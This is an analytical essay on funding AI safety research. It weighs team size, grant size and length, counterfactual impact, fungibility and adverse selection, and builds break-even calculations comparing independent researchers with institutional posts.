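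Lin, Yang and Wu (2026), in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*, replied that the new index wrongly classes almost any important paper as disruptive. Suppose 1,000 papers cite a discovery and 400 cite one of its references. At most 400 can cite both, so at least 600 cite the discovery without that reference, and the score for that reference must be positive. A famous paper with many obscure references will therefore score high even if it mainly extends one earlier breakthrough. The new index classed as disruptive 106 of the 107 Nobel Prize-winning papers that the original index had classed as building on earlier work.

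Lin and colleagues also compared papers with equally long reference lists. Papers with several authors were still more likely than solo papers to be among the 5% that built most strongly on earlier work. This supports the claim that large teams develop existing ideas, but it doesn't directly test whether small teams produce more of the most disruptive papers. Wu co-wrote both the original study and the reply, so the reply isn't an independent check.

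The objection to the new index seems right, and so does the objection to comparing teams on the old index without allowing for reference lists. The 72% figure isn't a good reason for a funder to pay extra for small teams. The dispute doesn't affect the results for highly cited papers, which don't use either index.

Even if small teams are more disruptive, a funder may not get more disruptive work by funding them. Wu and colleagues found that small teams with grants from several large government agencies were no more disruptive than large teams. Cautious reviewers may have chosen safe projects, or researchers may have felt bound to the plans they had submitted.

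### Do larger grants produce more per dollar?

Fortin and Currie (2013), in *Big Science vs. Little Science*, studied 374 university researchers in three fields who won grants from Canada's main funder of natural science in 2002. They modelled each researcher's impact I as a power of the grant F:

I = a × F^b

If b is 1, doubling the grant doubles the impact. If b is less than 1, impact grows more slowly than the grant, so impact per dollar falls as grants get larger. The table converts their estimates of b into the extra impact associated with doubling a grant.

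| Measure | Animal biology | Chemistry | Ecology and evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 32% | 79% | 31% |
| Citations | 69% | 120% | 66% |
| Citations of best paper | 48% | 73% | 49% |
| Number of highly cited papers | 16% | 16% | 35% |

A figure below 100% means diminishing returns. The only figure above 100%, for citations in chemistry, is not statistically different from 100%. Fortin and Currie estimate that two grants yielded 20% more highly cited papers than one grant of twice the size.

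Grant size explained at most 28% of the differences between researchers. On average, researchers whose funding rose didn't publish more as a result. The best predictor of a researcher's later impact was their earlier impact, regardless of how their funding changed. If funders gave more money to people who were already productive, the figures in the table overstate what a larger grant achieves.

There is a case for concentrating money. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* (2025) notes that some science needs expensive shared facilities, and that small groups may not have enough people for productive exchanges between colleagues. The evidence reviewed in *Size, Accumulation and Performance for Research Grants* (2016) suggests a threshold of about five to eight people in a research group, but does not conclusively show economies of scale. That is some reason to help a group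 of three grow to seven, but not to expect a group of 30 to produce more per person than a group of seven.

### Longer grants and more freedom

The most encouraging evidence for flexible funding comes from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a US charity that funds biomedical researchers for at least several years and lets them change direction. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compared HHMI investigators with scientists who depended mainly on the National Institutes of Health (NIH). NIH grants typically lasted three to five years, paid for specific projects and were hard to renew after a failure.

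They began with 73 investigators whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995, and 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes. Dropping people with no good match in the other group left 69 investigators and 348 prize winners. They gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled HHMI investigators, and compared how each group's output changed over time.

HHMI investigators published an estimated 39% more papers than they would have without the appointment. They published 55% more papers in the top 5% by citations and 97% more in the top 1%. They also published 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had written before their appointment, which Azoulay and colleagues see as a sign that the investigators took more risks. But total output rose by about as much, so the share of papers that did this badly may have barely changed. This comparison is rough because the 39% and 35%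 figures come from different methods.

The study is about output and its spread, and the authors are careful not to claim a gain in papers per dollar. HHMI provided generous budgets, and its investigators published no more papers per dollar than scientists with NIH funding. Whether they produced more top papers per dollar depends on how much more they cost. At 1.4 times the cost, 97% more papers in the top 1% would mean about 40% more of them per dollar:

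1.97 / 1.4 = 1.41

At twice the cost, there would be no gain. Some of the extra citations may also have been diverted from other scientists' papers. *The missing Nobels* (2026), a review of scientific prizes, reports that after a scientist's HHMI appointment, related papers by others lost citations. Azoulay and colleagues thought HHMI's prestige had a small effect, based on earlier work on citations of papers that investigators had written before their appointment.

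HHMI investigators published at a similar rate to the other group for three years and pulled ahead only after four or five. Azoulay and colleagues considered three-year NIH grants short, but most of the alignment stipends described earlier lasted only six months or a year. Independent researchers may therefore be free to choose their questions but have little time to recover from a bad choice.

HHMI changed the length of funding, its size, the quality of feedback and the consequences of failure all at once. Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, tried to separate the effect of length from that of size. They surveyed 4,175 US professors and offered each an imaginary grant, with an amount from $100,000 to $2 million and a length from two to ten years, both chosen at random. They then asked each professor to pick, from a list of five, the two changes the grant would make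 to their research.

Longer grants made tenured professors more willing to take risks, but not those without tenure. Increasing the grant from $100,000 to $2 million raised the share of people who chose to expand existing projects by about 8 percentage points. It lowered the share who chose new directions by about 5 points, but that result could be due to chance, given how many effects the study tested.

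These are small effects for a twentyfold difference in money. For more realistic changes of 15 to 30%, Myers and Tham estimate effects of only 1 to 2 points. The professors also cared much more about money than time. On average, they would give up only about $50,000 for an extra year to spend a grant, when the average grant in the experiment was nearly $800,000.

The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Myers and Tham asked what people planned to do if offered an imaginary grant, and people may act differently with real money. But because they assigned the offers at random, their result can't come from better scientists getting better grants, while the HHMI result could. They think the terms of a grant may matter more for who applies than for how recipients work. That seems likely in alignment too, since someone with a mortgage may not apply for a six-month stipend.

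A professor without tenure isn't a perfect comparison for an independent researcher, but neither has a secure job. If longer grants encourage risk-taking only in people with job security, lengthening a stipend from six months to a year may not make the research bolder, though it would still halve the number of applications the researcher has to write.

### Does the money change anything?

*Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* (2026) found no significant difference in papers or citations between successful and unsuccessful applicants for UK early-career medical awards. The winners raised much more research money afterwards, so the awards would look more effective if judged by later fundraising than by publications.

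*The Impact of Funding through the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists* (2014) reached a similar conclusion about young medical researchers in Russia. It also combined the Russian results with studies from the United States, Germany, Norway and Denmark, and found a small gain for grant winners. The study attributes the gain to the normal development of people who were already publishing a lot rather than to the grants.

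If the unsuccessful applicants in these studies kept their jobs or found other money, much of the research would have happened without the grants, which would lower the grants' counterfactual share. The same might be true of an alignment researcher who already has a university post, but it is less likely for someone with no employer, who may have to take an unrelated job if the application fails. A stipend for an independent researcher could therefore have a higher counterfactual share than a research grant to a professor, though many rejected independent researchers probably find a post or another funder.

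### What carries over to alignment?

The biggest difference from independent alignment research is that most scientists in these studies had an employer. The Canadian grants paid for supplies, students and fieldwork, while universities paid the researchers' salaries. Diminishing returns on these grants therefore don't imply diminishing returns on total spending, including salaries.

Suppose a university pays $150,000 for an ecologist's salary and benefits, and a funder doubles the ecologist's grant from $30,000 to $60,000. If the number of papers rises by 31%, as in the table, papers per grant dollar fall by 34%. But the full cost rises only from $180,000 to $210,000, so papers per dollar of full cost go up by 12%:

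1.31 / ($210,000 / $180,000) = 1.12

If the extra money caused the extra papers, the small grant produces more papers per dollar of the funder's money, but the large one produces more per dollar when the salary is included. If the extra money caused no extra papers, as results for researchers whose funding changed suggest, the small grant is better on both measures.

An independent researcher on a stipend has no separate salary, so a $100,000 stipend cut in half pays for six months of work instead of twelve, or for someone willing to live on $50,000. The Canadian results therefore don't show that funders should split stipends into smaller ones. They are more useful for deciding how much compute or how many assistants to give someone whose pay is already covered.

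Team size is also a poor measure of independence. A professor who writes a paper alone still has a salary, a library and colleagues. Three METR employees who write a paper together are a small team, and an independent researcher with nine co-authors is part of a large one. Even if small teams turn out to be more disruptive, a funder couldn't conclude from that whether their members should work independently or for an institution.

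The original disruption result held in about 90% of disciplines, but the consistent exceptions included computing and engineering, the fields closest to alignment. Researchers in those fields publish mainly at conferences, and the data covered only journals. None of these databases would capture forum posts well either. Patent data fits alignment even less well, since few alignment researchers have a reason to file a patent.

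Two conclusions depend less on these differences: size alone is weak evidence of efficiency, and people working alone are more likely to do well on problems that are hard to divide, especially if they have worked with others before. None of the studies of grants or groups found convincing evidence that output grows faster than spending. An institution that costs 2.5 times as much per research-year would therefore need a specific advantage to produce 2.5 times as much, such as access to unreleased models or a problem that several people can divide.

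Past work also seems to predict future work better than grant size does. Fortin and Currie found this among Canadian scientists, and Sempere's review of Long-Term Future Fund grants also pointed to prior work as a predictor. Both are correlations, but they suggest that a funder with $300,000 should spend more effort comparing applicants' earlier research than deciding in advance whether to fund individuals or an organisation.

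## Which option gives more per dollar once the alternatives are counted?

A year of research for $125,000 is a bargain if the researcher would otherwise have written advertising software, but not if another funder was about to pay for it. The share of the research that happens only because of the funding can therefore matter as much as the price.

### What the researcher would have done

Fund managers sometimes wrote down what they expected to happen without a grant. When the Long-Term Future Fund gave Joseph Bloom $50,000 to study the inner workings of a small model trained to act in a simple environment, Thomas Larsen, a guest manager, expected that without the money Bloom would try another funder and then look for an engineering job at a safety organisation. Larsen thought people usually got more done in such jobs than alone, and encouraged Bloom to apply for them. But so many people wanted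 the jobs that Bloom would probably not get one, and in that case Larsen thought the independent work was well worth funding.

The table shows this reasoning as a calculation. The probabilities and outputs are invented, and one unit of output is the research the person would do with the grant.

| Without the grant | Chance | Research they would do | Gain from the grant | Gain including freed money and jobs |
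|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another funder pays | 30% | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| They join a safety team | 20% | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.7 |
| They continue unpaid, part time | 20% | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| They take unrelated work | 30% | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.82 |

The last column also counts how the freed money and the open job are used. If the grant saves another funder from paying, that funder can support its next-best project, worth 0.8 here. If the grant keeps someone out of a safety team, the team hires the next candidate, who produces 1.2 units instead of 1.5 and would otherwise have done no alignment research. Including these effects raises the counterfactual share from 34% to 82%. The wider count is closer to what a donor should care about, but it depends on guesses about projects and candidates the donor has never seen.

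The chance that another funder would pay for a project has probably risen. Asya Bergal, a former chair of the fund, writes in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* that she believes accepting applications at any time brought in projects that other funders couldn't reach. She put the overlap between the fund's stronger applicants and applicants to Open Philanthropy's programmes at only about 10%. Other funders have since grown. The *AI safety funder bulletin* estimates that two large ones, Longview and Macroscopic, are giving at least three times as much as in 2025. Much of this money is still hard for an unknown individual to get. Macroscopic, for example, finds most of its grants through its own research and doesn't answer most proposals.

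Nobody seems to have measured the counterfactual share, even for fellowships, which have hundreds of alumni to ask. Chris Clay collected more than 600 profiles from nine programmes for *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* and found that around 80% of alumni still worked in AI safety. That figure doesn't show how many would have worked in the field anyway. Clay asked for collaborators to study that question, but *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* found no sign that anyone had done so. Asking alumni may not settle it. One person told MATS both that the programme had brought an outcome forward by more than six months and that the outcome might never have happened otherwise.

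### When the organisation would have paid anyway

Fungibility is an organisation's ability to shift its other money when a donor pays for one of its projects. Caleb Parikh worried about this when Conjecture, an AI safety company, asked the Long-Term Future Fund for $72,827 to hold a two-day workshop in Japan. The workshop would bring together about 20 Japanese AI researchers and 20 alignment researchers from the US and UK. Parikh liked the plan and recommended the grant, but because of his doubts he modelled it as about a quarter as cost-effective as he otherwise would have.

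Fungibility was only one of those doubts. Organisations with flexible money have a reason to show funders their most attractive projects, which they would often pay for themselves, and spend the savings on something less valuable. Parikh also worried that the workshop would give Conjecture more influence, because he had concerns about its chief executive's integrity and judgement. He didn't say how much each doubt contributed to the overall discount, and didn't consider that discount especially reliable.

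A simple formula gives some idea of how much fungibility could explain:

value of the grant, relative to the project = (1 − p) + p × v

Here p is the chance that the organisation would have paid for the project anyway, and v is the value of whatever it buys with the freed money, relative to the project. If the workshop had a 50% chance of going ahead without the grant and the freed money was half as useful, the grant would keep 75% of its value. With the same p, the grant would keep 25% only if v were −0.5, meaning that Conjecture would spend the freed money on something harmful. If the freed money did neither good nor harm, p would have to be 75% to give the same result. Fungibility alone could explain the discount, but only on pessimistic assumptions, and Parikh's concerns about Conjecture's leadership probably account for part of it.

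The same formula applies to a research post. If an organisation has an 80% chance of hiring someone without the donation and would spend the freed money on work half as valuable, the donation keeps 60% of its apparent value. Earmarking the donation for the post doesn't help, because the organisation can move its unrestricted money elsewhere. A donor learns more by asking for two budgets, one with the donation and one without. For example, the difference between Forethought's baseline and expansion budgets shows which extra staff the money would pay for. An organisation that has enough money but too few mentors may hire nobody extra and add the donation to its reserves.

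Individuals can shift money too. Gavin Leech asked for between $8,000 and $17,000 to write the 2024 edition of a review of AI safety research. Richardson reports in *Reviewing AI safety regranting* that two Manifund regrantors gave $9,000 and other donors gave at least $12,000 more. Leech didn't produce the polished version for policymakers that the top of the range would have covered, so the surplus went towards the 2025 edition. The last donors therefore paid for the next year's review, regardless of what they intended.

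One funder's contribution can also free up another's money, as the cost-splitting on Lightcone Commons shows. Suppose a funder with $8 million and another with $2 million both want to fund a $100,000 project. If they split the cost in proportion to their budgets, they pay $80,000 and $20,000. Without the smaller funder, the larger one would have paid the full amount, so the smaller funder's $20,000 in effect pays for whatever the larger one supports next. This is true whether the recipient is an individual or an organisation.

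The money in a good grant may matter less than the work staff do beforehand. Coefficient Giving reports that for many of its best grants, staff first had to recruit a founder or more or less build the organisation themselves. By the time there was something to fund, the grant was far above the usual bar for funding. Almost any funder would have made it, so most of the credit belongs to the staff's earlier work.

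### Applicants whom others declined

A donor looking for projects nobody else will fund risks adverse selection, because better-informed funders may have already considered and rejected those projects. In *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking*, Linchuan Zhang, writing as Linch (2023), described disguised cases from his work at the Long-Term Future Fund. Perhaps the most common was an applicant whose earlier grant had produced mediocre results. In others, an expert said that a supposedly new line of research was standard in its field, or the fund found credible evidence of plagiarism or faked data. Some donors had told a colleague of Zhang's that they funded projects because they were confident the fund would and they could do it faster, but in several of these cases the fund had already rejected the project.

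Funders can also be too cautious. While Zhang was looking into minor concerns about one applicant, another funder paid without making the same checks, and as far as he could later tell, none of the concerns came true. In the comments, Austin Chen gave the example of his own company, Manifold, a forecasting platform that two programmes turned down before others funded it.

Suppose half of all applicants are good, and a large fund approves 70% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. A donor's own check is equally accurate and makes independent mistakes. The donor can choose from people the fund hasn't seen or from people it declined:

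| Share of applicants | Not yet seen by the fund | Declined by the fund |
|---|---|---|
| Good, before the donor's check | 50% | 27% |
| Good, after the donor's check | 78% | 57% |
| Good and without other funding, after the check | 23% | 57% |

Declined applicants are worse on average than accepted ones, but a donor's money makes more difference to the good ones because the fund won't support them. By this narrow measure, declined applicants are more than twice as good a choice. The advantage disappears if the fund would spend the money it saves when a donor supports an accepted applicant on projects at least 57% as valuable as a good one. It also disappears if the donor's vetting repeats the fund's mistakes, and a donor who relies on the same references and friends in the field is likely to repeat some of them.

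Adverse selection is probably a bigger problem for grants to independent researchers than for funding jobs at organisations. Some independent researchers apply for grants because employers have turned them down, although a rejection is weak evidence against them when jobs are so scarce. An employer checks references and sees the work every week, so it is more likely to notice faked data than a funder who reads a report every six months. But a small donor approached by an organisation has reason to ask why larger funders haven't covered its budget.

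Chen said Manifund had consulted other funders on about two of its first 20 grants. He thought this was worth doing for grants above roughly $50,000, but that for smaller ones the delay and interruptions could outweigh the benefit. Privacy rules also limit what funders can share. One commenter objected that if funders shared judgements privately, they could all adopt one manager's opinion and leave a good applicant with no other source of funding. Zhang agreed that funders shouldn't tell each other when a proposal fails to meet their bar, but wanted them to share findings about misconduct and about work that others couldn't examine.

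### The break-even condition

The break-even ratio introduced earlier needs one more term, a, for projects that depend on an unreleased model:

break-even ratio = [C(post) / C(independent)] × [s(independent) / s(post)] × a

C is the full cost, s is the counterfactual share, and a is the fraction of the project's value that an independent researcher can achieve without an employee's access. For projects that don't need that access, a is 1. The post gives more per dollar if an employee produces more than this many times as much as an independent researcher.

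The next table gives low, middle and high values for each input. The cost figures come from the estimates above. The counterfactual shares and the values of a are guesses.

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent research-year, without compute | $105,000 | $125,000 | $155,000 |
| Institutional research-year, without compute | $210,000 | $317,000 | $490,000 |
| Counterfactual share, for either option | 35% | 70% | 90% |
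| Compute for work on open models | $8,000 | $35,000 | $145,000 |
| Compute for a frontier project | $18,000 | $100,000 | $300,000 |
| Value achievable without frontier access (a) | 0% | 25% | 100% |

Both researchers pay the same for compute. For example, the ratio in the middle case for interpretability on open models is ($317,000 + $35,000) / ($125,000 + $35,000) = 2.2.

| Break-even ratio | Every input favours the post | Middle | Every input favours the independent researcher |
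|---|---|---|---|
| Theorist | 0.5 | 2.5 | 12 |
| Interpretability on open models | 0.5 | 2.2 | 11 |
| Project needing frontier access | 0 | 0.5 | 11 |

The outer columns are unlikely because every input would have to favor the same option, but they show how easily an advocate could justify either answer. The middle column is more useful when combined with a guess about output, such as that supervision, colleagues and better tools make an employee 1.5 times as productive.

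An independent theorist produces about 70% more per dollar than an employed one. This holds even if either cost is set to the value least favourable to independence, including a cost of only $210,000 for the employee's post. The employee produces more per dollar if they are more than 2.5 times as productive, or if the independent theorist's counterfactual share, the part of their research that wouldn't happen without the grant, is below 41%. The second is more likely, because theory needs little equipment and someone with savings might carry on without a grant. A person who would do 60% as much research unpaid has a share of only 40%.

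In the interpretability case, the independent researcher produces nearly 50% more per dollar than the post. Compute alone would have to cost about $259,000 a year to reverse that. A counterfactual share below 48% would also reverse it, which could easily happen because AI companies and nonprofits both hire people with these skills. The break-even ratio is 1.1 with the narrow share of 34% from the earlier example, which favours the post, and 2.6 with the wide share of 82%, which favours the independent researcher. A funder who uses the wide count for individuals has to use it for posts too, since the person an organisation hires also had other options.

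For the frontier project, the post produces about three times as much per dollar, and the result depends on access. To break even, an independent researcher without the employee's access would have to achieve at least 81% of the project's value. Even an unpaid researcher who cost the donor only $100,000 in compute would have a break-even ratio of about 1.0, still below 1.5. If a company gave the researcher full access, the ratio would rise to 1.9 and the independent option would produce more per dollar.

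### A company post or a grant

Sometimes a researcher would otherwise take a safety job at an AI company, at no cost to donors. A grant then costs the donor a full year's funding but adds only the difference in value between the researcher's work on the grant and the work they would have done at the company.

Take someone whose year of independent research would cost $250,000, the earlier estimate for a person who could get a job at METR. They would produce 1.2 units of research on a grant. What the donor gains depends on how the donor values their work at the company and on whether the company finds a replacement:

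| At the company | Gain from the grant | Cost per unit gained |
|---|---|---|
| They produce 1 unit, and nobody replaces them | 0.2 | $1,250,000 |
| They produce 1 unit, and a replacement produces 0.8 | 1.0 | $250,000 |
| They produce 0.5 units, and nobody replaces them | 0.7 | $357,000 |
| Their work does harm worth −0.5 units, and nobody replaces them | 1.7 | $147,000 |

A donor could instead spend $125,000 on someone who would produce one unit with the funding and leave the field without it. That costs less per unit than every row in the table, including the one where the company's work is harmful. To match it, the grant has to produce a gain of two units, for instance by funding a researcher who would produce three units independently and one at the company.

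Such people exist, but they may cost more than $250,000. Coefficient Giving's letter mentions candidates who could earn millions a year working on safety at large AI companies. Under the Long-Term Future Fund's 70% rule, someone with a $1 million offer would receive a $700,000 stipend, and the gain needed to match the cheaper researcher would rise to at least 5.6 units.

Cost figures can't settle the disagreement about company work. Some people think much of it makes dangerous products look safer than they are. Ryan Kidd understands that concern but on the whole disagrees, and about a fifth of MATS alumni work on safety at for-profit companies. Others worry that, without grants, people will join AI companies even when they would do better work elsewhere. A donor who shares that worry should look for researchers with a specific project that a company wouldn't let them do or publish, because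 paying someone to continue much the same work outside the company achieves very little.

### Twenty small grants or one team?

So far, the calculations have used averages. Suppose instead that a $50,000 grant has a one-in-twenty chance of leading to a result worth 100 units, and otherwise produces one unit. Twenty such grants cost $1 million and have an expected value of:

20 × (0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 1) = 119 units

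The rare success accounts for 100 of these units, or 84%. But there is a 36% chance that none of the twenty grants succeeds on that scale.

The same $1 million could pay for a team. At $125,000 a year, the grants buy eight research-years, while at $317,000 the team gets about 3.2. If both had the same chance of a large success per research-year, the grants would produce one on average and the team 0.4. To match the grants, the team would need a success rate about 2.5 times as high, or successes about 2.5 times as large, which is the ratio of their yearly costs. The twenty grants do better here only because independent research is cheaper, since splitting the money among more people doesn't by itself raise the expected number of successes.

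Other factors can favour the team. Each $50,000 grant lasts about five months, and some discoveries take years, though a funder concerned about this could give four independent researchers two years each for the same $1 million. Deciding on twenty small grants would also cost $68,000 at the earlier estimate of $3,400 each, compared with $3,400 for the team. And the small grants spread risk less if one fund manager chooses twenty people who all believe in the same approach, because they may all fail for the same reason.

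Small grants let a funder change its mind. With $1 million, it could spend half on twenty grants of $25,000 and keep the rest for the two most promising recipients. This helps only if early results show who is promising, and experts often disagree about that. Funding people this way also favours those who can show something after two or three months, which theorists often can't. A funder that supports a team for a year has fewer chances to stop, though it can make the second half of the money depend on progress.

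Losses matter as well. Chen compared funding early projects to investing in start-ups, where missing one enormous success costs more than backing many failures. Jeff Kaufman replied that an investor can lose only the investment, while a bad grant can do real damage, for example by paying for combative outreach or for someone careless with dangerous information. Chen answered with two imaginary sets of 100 projects:

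| | Large successes | Harmful projects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm is limited | 1 worth +1,000 | 4 worth −100 each | +600 |
| Harm is severe | 2 worth +1,000 each | 3 worth −1,000 each | −1,000 |

Suppose careful screening removes all the harmful projects but also halves the chance of each success. In the first set, the total falls to +500, so screening isn't worth it. In the second, it rises from −1,000 to +1,000. Chen thinks the first set is more realistic, because the best projects do far more good than the worst do harm. That seems right for most technical research, where a failed project usually just wastes money. It is less clear for outreach, or for research that could help someone build a more dangerous system.

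### The chance that a grantee founds an organisation

Some of the largest successes come from what a grantee does later. In 2019, Coefficient Giving gave $250,000 to a side project by students connected to the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative. The project became MATS, which started with five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. Few early grants have led to anything as large, so MATS is not a typical return on $250,000.

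The funding of Timaeus, a research organisation that studies how structure forms inside AI models during training, illustrates how to assign credit for an early grant. Four Manifund regrantors gave its future founders $143,200 to find out whether the idea was worth pursuing. The team then started Timaeus and raised more money, including $500,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Richardson thinks they would probably have raised the later money anyway, and that the early grants mainly let them start several months sooner. Jesse Hoogland, one of the founders, is more confident that the early support helped them raise the rest.

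If research loses 20% of its value with each year of delay, as in the Center for AI Safety's model, starting six months sooner is worth about 11% of everything that moves forward:

1 − 0.8^0.5 = 0.11

If the grant brought ten research-years forward by six months, the gain equaled about one extra research-year. The grant cost $143,200, which is close to the ordinary price of a year of independent research, and this comparison leaves out anything the team learned during the grant. The gain from speed would be smaller with a lower discount rate.

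For an ordinary applicant, the founding chance has to be multiplied by what the organisation adds. Suppose a grantee has a 2% chance of founding an organisation that wouldn't otherwise exist. Over its lifetime, later donors pay for work worth 50 research-years, but their money would have bought 40 elsewhere. The organisation adds ten, so the founding chance is worth 0.2 research-years per grant:

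0.02 × (50 − 40) = 0.2

A $50,000 grant buys 0.4 research-years directly. A smaller than 5% chance that it also leads to a new organization would raise its value by half, and a 5% chance would more than double it. That chance adds nothing if the organization's later donors could have done just as well elsewhere.

Employees also start organisations, as former OpenAI staff did with Anthropic and the Alignment Research Center. Twenty grants support twenty possible founders, while a $1 million team has about three, so each team member would need to be about six times as likely to start a good organisation for the team to match the grants. That could be true if starting one takes the experience that Neel Nanda thinks it does.

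The two options can also be hard to separate when an organisation's founder previously received individual grants. In 2022 the Long-Term Future Fund gave Marius Hobbhahn $30,103 for AI safety research and $50,000 to pilot a programme to help promising people enter the field faster. By 2023 he had founded Apollo Research. If the grants helped him do so, some of Apollo's value should count toward independent research, but the public grant list doesn't show whether they did.
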